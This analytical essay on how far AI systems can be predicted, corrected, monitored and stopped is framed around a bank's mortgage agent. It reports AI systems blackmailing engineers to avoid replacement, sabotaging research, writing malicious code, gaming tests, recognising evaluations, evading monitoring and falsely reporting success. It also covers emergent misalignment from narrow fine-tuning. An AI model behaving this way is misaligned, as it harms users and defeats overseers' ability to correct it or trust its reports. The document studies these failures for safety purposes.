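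Trials are less informative for language models than for lithium, partly because lithium stays the same from year to year while models change with each release. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of AISI's scenarios and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%, while the rate for OpenAI's models rose from 0% to 7% to 32% over three releases. A bank that had carefully tested one of these models would have learned little about the next. Trials also depend on blinding. Researchers don't tell patients whether they have received the drug or a dummy pill, because patients' expectations can affect the result. A model that recognises a test is no longer blinded, and testers don't yet have a dependable way to restore the blinding.

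Even so, the mortgage bank can learn a lot about how its agent behaves without interpreting it. Before launch, the bank can test the agent to measure its accuracy and the rates of known mistakes. After launch, staff can check a random sample of real conversations, which match the conditions of use exactly and contain no test for the agent to recognise. If they check 1,000 a month and find no dangerous advice in a year, they can put the rate below about 250 in a million. They might still miss the first few cases of dangerous advice, and they would have to start counting again whenever the developer replaced the model.

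## How far AI behaviour can be corrected

Suppose one of the bank's monthly checks finds that the mortgage agent told a customer to stop his repayments while he waits for a better offer. The bank has six ways to keep this from happening again, listed here from fastest to slowest. The times are approximate because a service with millions of users takes longer to change than one with a thousand.

| Correction | Who can make it | Time needed | Cause or symptom |
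|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the system | Whoever runs it; a customer who rents it can disconnect | Seconds to minutes | Symptom: the fault returns when the system does |
| Remove a permission | Whoever runs the software around the model | Minutes to hours | Symptom: the fault remains but can do less harm |
| Change the instructions | The deployer, and the developer in its own products | Minutes to write, longer to test | Cause, if the old instructions were to blame |
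| Filter the outputs | Anyone whose software sits between the model and the reader | Hours to weeks | Symptom |
| Return to an earlier version | Whoever runs the model and still has the old version | About a day for a very large service | Cause, if it arrived with the update |
| Retrain | Whoever holds the weights; a renter, if the developer allows it | Days to months | Sometimes the cause |

Stopping the agent is quick because nobody has to know what is wrong with it, but it also ends the good advice. Removing a permission is less disruptive. If the agent can no longer change repayment dates, it may still give the bad advice but can't act on it. A filter, usually a second program that checks each reply before the customer sees it, catches only the kinds of mistake it was built to recognise.

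Whether a model can be returned to an earlier version or retrained depends heavily on who runs it. A bank that rents its agent can go back to an earlier version only if the supplier still offers one. The Pentagon was running copies of Claude that Anthropic could correct only by training a replacement.

### OpenAI goes back a version

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then its main model, in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company finished the release on Friday and monitored how people used the model for two days. By Sunday the problem was clear. Late that night, staff reduced much of the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before each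 conversation. On Monday they started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable.

OpenAI traced the flattery to training. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. One rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up, and users tend to like answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

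The company could restore the old version without being sure of any of this. Restoring an earlier version removes everything that came with an update, including unidentified causes and the improvements. It works only if an acceptable earlier version exists.

Noticing the problem took longer than fixing it. OpenAI's automatic tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update before release liked it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured flattery, and the company trusted the test results and user feedback over the expert testers. It has since promised to test for flattery and to let concerns about a model's personality block a release. None of this could take back the advice people had already received from ChatGPT, which had an audience of 500 million people a week at the time, according to OpenAI's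 *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

### xAI rewrites the instructions

Elon Musk's company xAI has mostly tried to correct its chatbot, Grok, by editing its system prompt. This works well when the prompt is the problem. In February 2025 somebody at the company added a line telling Grok to ignore sources claiming that Musk or Donald Trump spreads misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI engineer, said the company removed the line as soon as users pointed it out (Fortune, 2025). In May another unauthorised edit made Grok bring up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball or a picture of a dog. xAI restored the old prompt and promised to publish its prompts, review changes more strictly and monitor Grok around the clock.

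The prompt was not the only influence on Grok's answers. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) describes tests in April in which Grok no longer repeated its earlier criticism of Musk and Trump, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The outlet suspected that the company was also adjusting Grok in ways that outsiders could not see.

The worst episode began at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, when an update brought some discarded instructions back into use. Over the next 16 hours Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI paused its replies, and for a while Grok could answer only with images, as the blog post *No Grok No* recorded. The company told CBS News and others that it had taken steps to ban hate speech before Grok posts. Meanwhile its engineers removed instructions one by one to find which ones had caused the behaviour.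 They blamed three passages, including "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct" and an instruction to reply like a human and keep things engaging, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

These experiments are fairly good evidence that the instructions triggered the behaviour. The private version of Grok, which people use outside the social network X, also seems to have behaved normally. But *No Grok No* argues that the same wording would not have made ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini behave this way. This is a reasonable guess, and if it is right, the instructions caused the behaviour only in combination with Grok's weights. Deleting the instructions stopped the posts but did not change the weights.

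Musk seems to have reached a similar view. On 12 July he wrote that he had spent several hours on the system prompt trying to avoid both left-wing answers and "mechahitler", but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025) reproduces the post, in which he hoped the next model would be better.

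By then xAI had released Grok 4, which had a new fault. When someone asked for its view on a controversial subject, it often searched for Musk's opinion first. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reported that the company added a note to the prompt saying that this was not the policy it wanted and that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works". Grok 4 also has no surname, so when people asked for one, it searched the web, found a popular joke about the previous week's posts and answered "MechaHitler". xAI had stopped the original behaviour, but the results were still online, where the next model could find them. Willison recorded the remedy, an instruction not to trust outside sources about Grok's identity and to avoid searching for it, to which xAI later had to add the words "even when asked".

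New York Times reporters tested the edits to Grok's prompt by asking it 41 political questions under successive versions. By 11 July the edits had moved more than half of the answers to the right, as Musk wanted. But about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to a passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025).

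OpenAI had an easier job than xAI because it wanted GPT-4o to behave as it had a week earlier, and it still had that version. xAI may have had no earlier version to restore, since perhaps no version of Grok had ever behaved the way it wanted.

### Training that carries over

Retraining is the only correction on the list that can give a model a new disposition. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic used retraining to address a fault in its Claude 4 models. When testers put these models in invented situations where an AI could reach its goal or avoid being replaced by doing something plainly wrong, the models sometimes did so, with wrongdoing such as blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing somebody for a crime.

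The researchers concluded that the main cause was a gap in the safety training, nearly all of which had consisted of chats without tools. When the model was given a mailbox and a goal, it fell back on what it had learned from ordinary text, which includes a good deal of science fiction about treacherous AIs. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the AI in the scenario was not called Claude.

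The obvious correction was to train on situations like the tests. The team generated thousands of such situations, kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI did nothing wrong, and trained Sonnet 4 on those transcripts. Its average rate of misbehaviour on the three tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the team trained it on new transcripts in which the AI also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%. The AI behaved well in both sets, so the improvement came from the reasons it gave. With nearly three times as much of this material, the rate fell to about 1%.

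The team got about the same result with 3 million tokens of training data that did not resemble the tests as with 85 million tokens of imitation tests. In the smaller set, the AI advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma. The AI itself isn't in danger of being replaced and has nothing to sabotage. The quality of the data mattered a great deal. In the last step of producing it, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. When the researchers skipped that step, the rate was 19%.

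The two kinds of training differed more on other measures. Training on imitation tests improved the model's scores on the real tests but did not reduce misbehaviour in a separate, broader audit. The model trained on advice had the best overall score on an older version of that audit. Anthropic saw a similar pattern in a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which it trained on imitation tests. The model's blackmail rate fell to nearly zero, but in situations very different from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic did not train that way.

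In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution mixed with stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail and many simply portrayed difficult conversations. The improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning.

These are Anthropic's results on its own models, and Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why the methods work. They also don't claim that the methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if other parts of its training reward cheating. Anthropic has used the methods on every production model since Opus 4.5, presumably including Mythos 5, which still attacked a stranger's software project in July 2026. In December the company's interpretability team wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly".

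A bank that retrains its mortgage agent should expect the same problem. If it trains the agent on a thousand conversations about pausing repayments, the agent will probably pass a test on that subject. The bank would learn more by testing something else, such as whether the agent encourages people to hide debts from a lender. Kutasov and colleagues consider training on imitation tests risky because it can stop the original test from revealing the fault while leaving most of the fault in place.

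### Training that spreads harm

Training a model on one task can also have unwanted effects on its behaviour in unrelated tasks. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Nature, January 2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks answered with insecure code. As they expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. But it also gave malicious answers to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to programming, writing, for example, that AIs should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o never gave such answers. When the more capable GPT-4.1 was trained the same way, the figure was about 50%.

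They then changed the training data to find out why. Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example for a computer security class. So the effect seems to depend on what the examples imply about the assistant's intentions. Along with the code, the model apparently learned the bad character of a programmer who would secretly put a vulnerability in someone else's software. This fits Anthropic's finding that a model learns more from the reasons for good behaviour than from the behaviour alone.

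Other training material has had the same effect. In one study that Betley and colleagues cite, training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations of extreme sports produced misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. A bank that retrained its agent on old sales calls, including some from a mis-selling scandal, might therefore find that the agent does worse things than pressure customers to buy. Nobody yet knows how likely that is, because most of the experiments used examples that AI models had written. One that used real human errors did cause broad misbehaviour, but it also made the model incoherent, which a bank would notice.

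Stopping the training early is not a simple solution, since Betley and colleagues found no convenient point at which a model had learned the task without becoming misaligned. Correcting the model afterwards looks more promising. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that a little more training on harmless data can reverse the misalignment, even if the data are unrelated to ethics.

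People who hold the weights can also adjust the model's activations. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) describes a Llama model that gave misaligned answers 23% of the time after training on bad medical advice. Strengthening a single feature connected with the assistant's description of its own role reduced the rate to below 2%. Models trained on bad security advice were harder to correct. In two of the model families, weakening the features that caused the most misbehaviour when strengthened did not correct the problem.

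A correction of this sort can even backfire. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), Drake and Eberstadt found that deleting the pattern for a bad persona from a model's activations during harmful training reduced the resulting misbehaviour. An engineer would have good reason to expect that pushing the activations away from that pattern during training would also reduce it, but this raised it from about 24% to 51%, possibly because training adjusted the weights to counteract the push and the adjustment remained when the push stopped. The result comes from one small model, one kind of training data and a single run per condition, so it may not hold elsewhere.

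The outcome also depends on what the model learned earlier. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on different documents about the values they should have, then gave both the same alignment training, and the models ended up with different values. A bank that downloads an open-weight model usually doesn't know what the model was trained on, so it can't count on a method that worked for another bank with a different model.

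### Why nobody can recall open weights

A developer that serves a model from its own machines can use all six corrections, and every user gets the result. If it publishes the weights, it can't apply any of them to the copies other people download. Deleting the weights file from its website doesn't affect those copies, which can run without an internet connection. If OpenAI had published the weights of the flattering GPT-4o, it could still have released the older version, but anyone who enjoyed the flattery could have kept using the flattering one.

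People who have the weights can also undo safeguards by retraining the model. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which grew out of a 2024 workshop of companies, academics and campaigners, notes that many open models run on fairly cheap hardware where nobody monitors their use. A licence can forbid harmful uses, but it is hard to enforce against somebody the developer can't identify. The report therefore relays a suggestion that developers test open models to a higher standard before release, because they can do little afterwards.

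Publishing a model's weights moves the power to correct it from one developer to everyone who holds a copy, and some of them will have no interest in correcting it. Others can still act: a website that hosts modified models can remove the dangerous ones, and a company that builds a product on an open model can repair its own copy.

### Whether a system would accept correction

All of this assumes that the system does not resist correction. Soares and colleagues introduced the term *corrigibility* in a 2015 paper of that name. They called an AI corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it, even though an agent pursuing a goal normally has a reason to resist. A corrigible agent should let people shut it down, should not deceive or manipulate them, should help keep its safety measures working, and should pass these traits on to any agents it builds.

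An agent can have a reason to resist being switched off even if it doesn't care about its own survival. Suppose it gets 10 points for finishing a task and none if somebody presses its off button first. It will score higher if it disables the button. If its designers offer 20 points for being switched off, it will try to get switched off, perhaps by frightening people. If they offer exactly the score it would otherwise have expected, it has nothing to gain from either outcome, but it also has nothing to gain from keeping the button working or giving one to the agents it builds. Soares and colleagues found no proposal that met all their requirements.

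Hadfield-Menell and colleagues took a different approach in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). Their agent wants whatever the human wants but isn't sure what that is. Suppose it is considering whether to restructure a customer's loan. It believes that this would help him with probability 0.6, which is worth +1, and harm him with probability 0.4, which is worth −1. It has three options:

- If it *acts*, it can expect 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.2.
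- If it *switches itself off*, it gets 0.
- If it *defers* to a person who always knows which it is, she allows the action when it would help and switches the agent off when it would not. The agent can expect 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6.

So the agent does best by leaving her in control of the switch, because she has information that it lacks. Suppose that she makes the wrong choice with probability *e*. She then allows a helpful action with probability 1 − *e* and a harmful one with probability *e*, so deferring to her is worth 0.6(1 − *e*) − 0.4*e* = 0.6 − *e*. Acting is worth 0.2, so deferring is better only if *e* is below 0.4.

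The threshold of 0.4 equals the agent's own chance of being wrong, and this holds whenever the agent thinks its action is good with a probability *p* of at least a half. Acting is then worth 2*p* − 1, and deferring to somebody with error rate *e* is worth *p* − *e*, so deferring is better only if *e* is less than 1 − *p*. An agent that is 95% sure will defer only to somebody who errs less than 5% of the time. The incentive to accept correction therefore shrinks as the agent becomes more confident, and a very capable system might often be confident, with or without good reason.

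The game makes several assumptions that fail for trained models:

- The agent's only aim is to do what the human wants. Training rewards a model for approved answers or finished tasks, and nobody can check from the weights what aim, if any, it has acquired.
- Its probabilities are honest. Mythos 5 repeatedly used bad arguments to conclude that its target was fictional, and in the terms of the game this pushed *p* towards 1.
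- It chooses whatever has the highest expected value. A language model may not choose in any such consistent way.
- The person sees the proposed action in time, and the agent can't influence her verdict. A bank employee usually sees the reply after the customer does, and she may have only the agent's account of what it did.

The game is still useful because it shows that designers would need an agent that is uncertain in the right way and overseers who are more reliable than the agent. In today's models, corrigibility is more a habit that training can strengthen or weaken. Much as Soares and colleagues would have predicted, one model in Anthropic's tests reasoned that being decommissioned would stop it from serving its goal, so it should use the engineer's affair against him. After training on the advice conversations, a model in the same position concluded that the new managers were entitled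 to replace it. That is encouraging, although a model may behave differently when it doesn't suspect a test.

Uuk and colleagues reviewed the evidence for eight properties that would make loss of control more likely. They judged the evidence "weakly plausible" for six of them, including strategic deception and self-preservation. They called it speculative for autonomous replication, on which two studies disagreed, and weakly implausible for situational awareness, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances. The last judgement already looks dated, because the review covers models only up to mid-2025 and later models often recognise tests. The review is also biased towards overstating the evidence, because the team chose studies partly for their influence, and striking results attract more attention than null ones. The review gives a reason to keep testing whether models accept correction,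 but no good reason to assume that they will or that they won't.

### Whether speed can make up for ignorance

Someone who can correct a system quickly enough may not need to understand it. OpenAI ended the flattery within two days of recognising it, acting on what it called an early assessment of the cause. Quick correction is probably enough for an agent that waives small fees.

But the time taken to correct a harm should be measured from when the harm starts, and noticing it usually takes up most of that time. Suppose the bank's agent sends 10,000 replies a day and one in a thousand is harmful, or ten a day. If staff read 50 random replies a day, they will find a harmful one about every 20 days, by which time the agent will have sent about 200. Taking an hour rather than a minute to switch it off would then add less than one harmful reply. Reading 500 replies a day would cut the 200 to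 about 20. A bank with money to spend on correction should therefore usually spend it on noticing problems.

The argument for speed fails if nobody can see the harm. A customer with the wrong mortgage may not find out until his rate changes five years later, and the employee who reads the conversation may think the advice sounds fine. Betley and colleagues also produced models that misbehaved only when a message contained a particular word. Uuk and colleagues warn that in the most severe cases of lost control, people might be unable to detect what had happened, trace it to an AI or recover from it.

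Some harm is visible but permanent. If a bank's AI agent persuades someone to sell his house, correcting the agent an hour later does not undo the sale. Publishing a model's weights is also permanent, as is much of what a chatbot posts in public.

Some harm is done before anyone can respond. Grok was online for 16 hours before xAI stopped it, while users on the same social network were publicly telling the company about the problem. An agent with access to a bank's payment system could do a lot of damage in seconds. The bank can protect itself by slowing the agent down, for instance by holding every change to a mortgage for a day before it takes effect. The delay makes the change reversible, but it helps only if somebody reviews the change that day and can tell that it is wrong.

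## How partial controllability is measured and graded

When a car's automatic steering fails, the outcome depends largely on whether the driver can react in time. Engineers have graded that ability since 2011 under ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety*, an international standard for electrical and electronic systems in production vehicles other than mopeds. They assign each way a system might fail to one of four controllability classes.

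| Class | Description | Drivers or other road users who can usually avoid harm |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Controllable in general | Nearly all (the standard sets no figure) |
| C1 | Simply controllable | 99% or more |
| C2 | Normally controllable | 90% or more |
| C3 | Difficult to control or uncontrollable | Less than 90% |

"Normally controllable" can therefore mean that one driver in ten comes to harm.

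Engineers also rate the severity of the likely injuries, from S1 (light or moderate) to S3 (possibly fatal), and how often cars are in the situation, from E1 (very rarely) to E4 (often). A table converts the three ratings into a required safety level from A to D, where D requires the most careful development and testing. The table is equivalent to adding the three numbers, with a sum of 7 giving level A, 8 giving B, 9 giving C and 10 giving D. Below 7, the maker's ordinary quality procedures are enough. Moving a failure from C3 to C2 therefore lowers the required level by one letter, as does making the injuries one class less severe.

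*Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System* (Becker, Yount and colleagues, 2018) applies the method for the American road safety agency. In one example, a car is travelling at 100 to 130 km/h on a divided highway when the system steers too little, and the car leaves the road and hits something solid. The severity is S3 and the exposure E4. If the driver isn't paying attention, the failure is in class C3, the sum is 10 and the system needs level D. If the driver is attentive, the same failure needs only level B, which at this severity and exposure corresponds to C1. The second rating assumes that the system's design keeps the driver engaged. Becker and colleagues cite one study in which distracted drivers took about 0.7 seconds to steer after a warning, and others in which drivers took around 10 seconds to return their attention to the road. At 120 km/h, a car covers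 23 metres in 0.7 seconds and 333 metres in 10 seconds.

Attention doesn't help with every failure. Becker and colleagues require level D when the system steers too much, even if the driver is attentive. They also put the most highly automated cars in C3 by default, because the standard gives no clear guidance for them and some have no steering wheel. By the same reasoning, an AI agent that acts before anyone can read its output belongs in C3.

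The choice of controllability class can be hard to justify. *Agonising Over ASILS* (2018), named after the standard's lettered safety levels, calls controllability the critical factor but finds it unclear what evidence should support a rating. Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* adds that engineers have to make many assumptions even with the standard's own examples.

### Grading the software's authority

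The car standard grades what people can do after a failure, while ISO/IEC's technical specification *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (TS 8200, 2024) covers what the system must provide for them. To be controllable, a system must be able to show its state to a controller, and it must accept and carry out instructions that change that state. These two conditions are practical versions of Kalman's tests for observability and controllability.

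TS 8200 recommends that designers define states that are meaningful for the system's work, last long enough to test, can be observed through logs or similar tools, and can be entered by a known set of operations. The software around a bank's AI agent can have such states, such as "drafting", "waiting for approval" and "suspended". Such states are harder to define for the model itself, because logs don't record conditions such as having misunderstood the customer.

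The specification counts every uncertain state as unsafe, but it calls a system *out of control* only if the system can't receive or carry out feasible instructions. A mortgage agent that kept giving terrible advice would be in an unsafe state, but not out of control as long as its off switch worked. ISO/IEC also tells designers to consider the *cost of control*, meaning the time, energy and side effects of intervening, and what might go wrong while control passes from one party to another.

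The US Defense Department's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E (2012), defines five software control categories based on how much authority the software has and whether anything can catch its mistakes.

| Category | What the software does |
|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls dangerous equipment, and nobody can detect a fault and step in before an accident |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls the equipment but leaves time for an independent safeguard to act, or displays information on which an operator must act at once |
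| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that somebody or something else must complete, or supplies information for critical decisions, with independent backups |
| 4. Influential | Gives operators safety information, but they don't have to act on it to prevent an accident |
| 5. No safety impact | Has no authority over dangerous equipment and supplies no safety information |

Engineers combine the category with the severity of the possible accident to decide how much checking the software needs. If autonomous software could kill someone, they must analyse its requirements, architecture, design and code, and test it in depth. If the software is only influential, they don't have to analyse the design or code.

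A trained model fits badly into this scheme. Engineers can analyse the code that runs it, but its behaviour comes from weights that nobody can fully interpret. The standard therefore calls for the most inspection where a model's opacity matters most. A developer can avoid this problem by giving the model less authority. If a person or an ordinary program has to complete each command, and independent safeguards cover each hazard, the model moves from category 1 to category 3 without a change to its weights.

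### Control, oversight and the organisation

Regulations often call for "human oversight" without specifying what the human should be able to do. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, therefore separate oversight from control. They define *control* as operational measures people take to prevent failures, either before or while a system acts. They define *oversight* as management and review that detect failures, repair the damage or give people a reason to do better. The bank's cap on fee waivers is control, and its monthly check of conversations is oversight. Oversight can prevent harm only by leading to control, as when a red team finds a flaw before launch and someone then fixes it.

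The boundary between oversight and control depends partly on how a system is described. A manager could describe a human inspector at the end of an automated production line as overseeing the line, or as part of a larger system that controls its own output. Manheim and Homewood accept either description, provided the company documents which one it means and how the arrangement can fail. Their distinction still helps readers interpret a company's promises, since "human oversight" may mean only that somebody will find out about a mistake afterwards.

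Sometimes nobody notices a failure. Manheim and Homewood consider the ability to detect failures the basic requirement of all oversight, and they point out that adding reviewers solves only part of the problem. A second reviewer may catch an error that the first was too tired to notice, but if neither understands a certain kind of error, adding a third won't help.

They also adapt a scale from Microsoft's Responsible AI Maturity Model to grade how well a team supervises its AI systems:

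1. The team hasn't defined the risks or measured whether its controls work. Manheim and Homewood call such controls "safety-washing".
2. It publicises safeguards based on a patchy view of the risks, and they miss important ones.
3. It publicly and correctly matches safeguards to risks, but doesn't monitor every important risk.
4. It pairs risks with suitable safeguards and documents them publicly, but only for some stages of the system's life, or without continuous monitoring.
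5. It covers all appropriate risks, including those that others have disclosed in similar systems, publishes the documentation before even internal use, and watches for new risks and uses.

This scale grades the organisation, not the system, so a company at level 5 could be running a model that no known method can adequately control, and a company at level 1 could be running a harmless word game. The scale also gives credit for publishing documents, so a careful bank that kept its documents private would get a low grade.

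A good grade can also become outdated without any change to the system. Manheim and Homewood describe a self-driving car whose safety plan relies on a passenger who can take over. The plan fails when someone uses the car to transport children, who can't take over.

### Grading a loss of control

Researchers have also tried to grade failures of control. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix and colleagues, 2025), as summarised by Chin and colleagues, grades each loss of control by its severity and persistence. Its three levels are deviation, bounded loss of control, and strict loss of control, in which the harm is extreme and lasting.

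Severity and persistence can rank the same two events in opposite orders. If an agent locks a bank's staff out of their email for an hour, the disruption is fairly severe but soon over. If it sends one customer's divorce papers to a stranger, far fewer people suffer, but nobody can undo the harm. Persistence depends on how well people can correct the system, so the same malfunction could get a different grade at a better-prepared bank. Stix and colleagues therefore consider the model's tools, its permissions and the setting in which people use it, as well as the model itself.

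Tkeshelashvili and colleagues (2026) instead propose seven indicators of the risk: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, acquiring resources without authorisation, goal misgeneralisation (when a model learns a goal that matched the intended one only during training) and drift in the model or its behaviour.

Some of the seven indicators are much easier to measure than others. If an agent rents computers without permission, the charge will appear on the bill. But a model that schemes well gives no sign of it, so a low score for scheming may mean either good behaviour or poor detection. The indicators also overlap. Scheming usually involves deception, so adding up the seven scores would count some behaviour twice. All seven describe the system, so they don't measure whether anyone could stop it.

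### What a cheating rate measures

Gray Swan, a security startup, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December 2026. The tracker reports how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Gray Swan counts an agent as cheating if it tampers with the program that scores it, reaches its goal in a way that defeats the purpose, or crosses a boundary it should have respected. One agent, told to free up space in a shared file store, deleted 9,100 MB that another team was using and finished without reporting it. Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios and averaged the results. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, had the highest rate, at 62.8% (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

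The rate is good evidence that these models differ in how readily they take forbidden shortcuts, but it is an average over 25 scenarios and can hide large variation between them. A score of 0.8% might mean that a model cheats in 0.8% of runs in every scenario, or that it cheats in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. The distinction would matter a lot to a company whose work resembled that one scenario. ISO 26262 requires engineers to use the worst rating for each hazard across all the situations they consider, and applying the same rule here would reveal the 20%.

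A cheating rate also doesn't measure how much harm each case would do, whether the user would notice it or how quickly anyone could correct it. AISI has warned that the consequences of cheating could grow as models become more capable, even if the rate stays the same, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

### How much of the score comes from the test

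Some critics object, with good evidence, that scores like these reflect the test more than the system. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 attempts. Under the ordinary instructions, 37.1% of the successful attempts involved cheating, such as looking up a published solution. Earlier audits of hacking tests found far less cheating. One by NIST, the American standards agency, found it in 0.3% of logs, and another found it in 3.4% of successful attempts. Part of the gap arises because NIST's figure is a percentage of all logs, which is bound to be lower than a percentage of successes.

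The measured cheating rate also depended on the wording of the instructions. When Kouremetis listed the forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, the rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. But four models cheated more under at least one of the warnings, and the cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the computers that ran the test.

The count also depends on what the testers can detect. NIST presents its figures as what its current tool detects, not as an absolute claim about any model. AISI used an AI monitor to find cheating in its own tests and treats the rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases.

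*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe evasion of monitoring in about 2% and severe misreporting of success in about another 2%. In one case, an agent deleted a test program it had failed to convert, then announced that the conversion was complete. These rates aren't comparable with Gray Swan's because the tasks and definitions differ, but they show that such behaviour also occurs outside tests.

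The objection is strongest against treating a score as a property of the model alone. A cheating rate belongs to a model with certain instructions and tools, facing a certain detector, just as a C1 belongs to a car with an attentive driver on a certain road. A company can deal with much of this by testing its own arrangement. (It still has to allow for small samples and for models that recognise tests.)

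### A profile for an office agent

Suppose the bank has an office agent that sorts email, books meetings, files documents and answers routine messages. A profile of the bank's control over the agent, with invented results, could look like this.

| Ability | What the bank measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting | Error in managers' forecasts of what the agent will do | 0.09 on routine requests, 0.30 on unusual ones |
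| Interpreting | Planted faults whose cause engineers can find | 9 of 20 |
| Noticing | Planted errors that staff or monitors report within a week | 30 of 100 |
| Correcting | Time from report to repair, and how often the error returns in another form | 2 days, 15% |
| Stopping | Unannounced drills in which the agent halts within five seconds | 20 of 20, with about 40 tasks left half done each time |

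Managers forecast how likely the agent is to do something, such as ask before it cancels a meeting. The bank squares the difference between each forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the agent did it and 0 if it didn't, and averages the squares. A manager who was 90% sure gets 0.01 if she was right and 0.81 if she was wrong. Someone who always answers "50%" gets 0.25, which is better than these managers scored on unusual requests.

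To measure interpretation, one group of engineers introduces faults into copies of the agent, using a misleading file or a bad batch of training examples, for instance, and another group tries to find the causes. The second group's answers can be checked only because the first group planted the faults, and real faults may be harder to trace. A bank that rents its model could plant a misleading file but couldn't inspect the model's weights, so its interpretation score would depend on the kind of fault.

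Noticing needs its own row because the bank can't correct a failure, or stop the agent because of one, until somebody knows about it. The bank plants harmless errors, such as a meeting in the wrong room, because it can't count the real ones that everybody missed. This row also tests whether staff use the tools they have. In METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, the agents sometimes deceived people, but none effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught every incident if somebody had applied it. (The list doesn't show that agents never do this. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in found some successfully falsified transcripts.)

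Repair time needs to be reported with the error rate on similar cases, because retraining can fix the case that revealed an error without fixing others like it. Stopping a system can also leave tasks half-finished, which TS 8200 would call part of the cost of control. If each stop leaves forty people waiting for replies, staff may hesitate to stop the system.

### One grade or several

Converting the profile into marks out of 100 and averaging them can hide a serious weakness. Suppose the stop button works every time but nobody ever notices a failure. The marks are 100 and 0, and their average of 50 looks mediocre, yet the bank would stop no failures. Improving the button wouldn't help, because nobody would have a reason to press it.

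Manheim and Homewood suggest a simple measure that avoids this mistake: coverage × detection × remediation. If the bank's checks cover 90% of failures, detect 30% of those and lead to a repair in 80% of the cases detected, the bank repairs 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.8, or about 22%, of all failures. The average of the three figures is 67%. If detection falls to zero, so does the product. However, the measure counts a lost file and a misspelt name as equal failures, and multiplication wouldn't work for the whole profile, because a bank that can't interpret its agent at all may still be able to correct it.

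A single grade helps buyers, who can't study full profiles of 20 models, and regulators, who have to set a threshold. It also makes it harder for a company to advertise its excellent stop button and leave out everything else.

Combining the scores into one grade, however, requires somebody to decide how much each ability counts, and different weights can rank the same two systems differently. Gray Swan publishes its 17 benchmarks separately. Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen scores 18.6% for cheating, 17.0% for sycophancy and 30.7% for dark patterns (manipulative design tricks), and no formula can settle how much sycophancy is as bad as one act of cheating. A grade that matters commercially also gives developers a reason to work on whatever raises it most easily.

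ISO 26262 offers a sensible compromise because it assigns a letter to each hazard rather than to the whole car, and that letter sets how much care the maker must take. A regulator could treat AI agents the same way, so the bank's office agent might need level A for booking rooms and level D for sending out customers' files.

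## How the degree of control bears on deployment

A bank that knows how well it controls an agent still has to decide what to let the agent do. It can choose the agent's tasks and permissions, who may use it, how closely staff watch it, and how long they have to undo its actions. If no combination of these is good enough, the bank should not deploy the agent.

### Ten failures a day

Suppose an agent carries out 10,000 tasks a day and gets 1% of them wrong. Staff and monitors catch 90% of those 100 failures in time, so 10 a day get through. The agent saves the bank £1 a task, or £10,000 a day. (All the figures are invented.)

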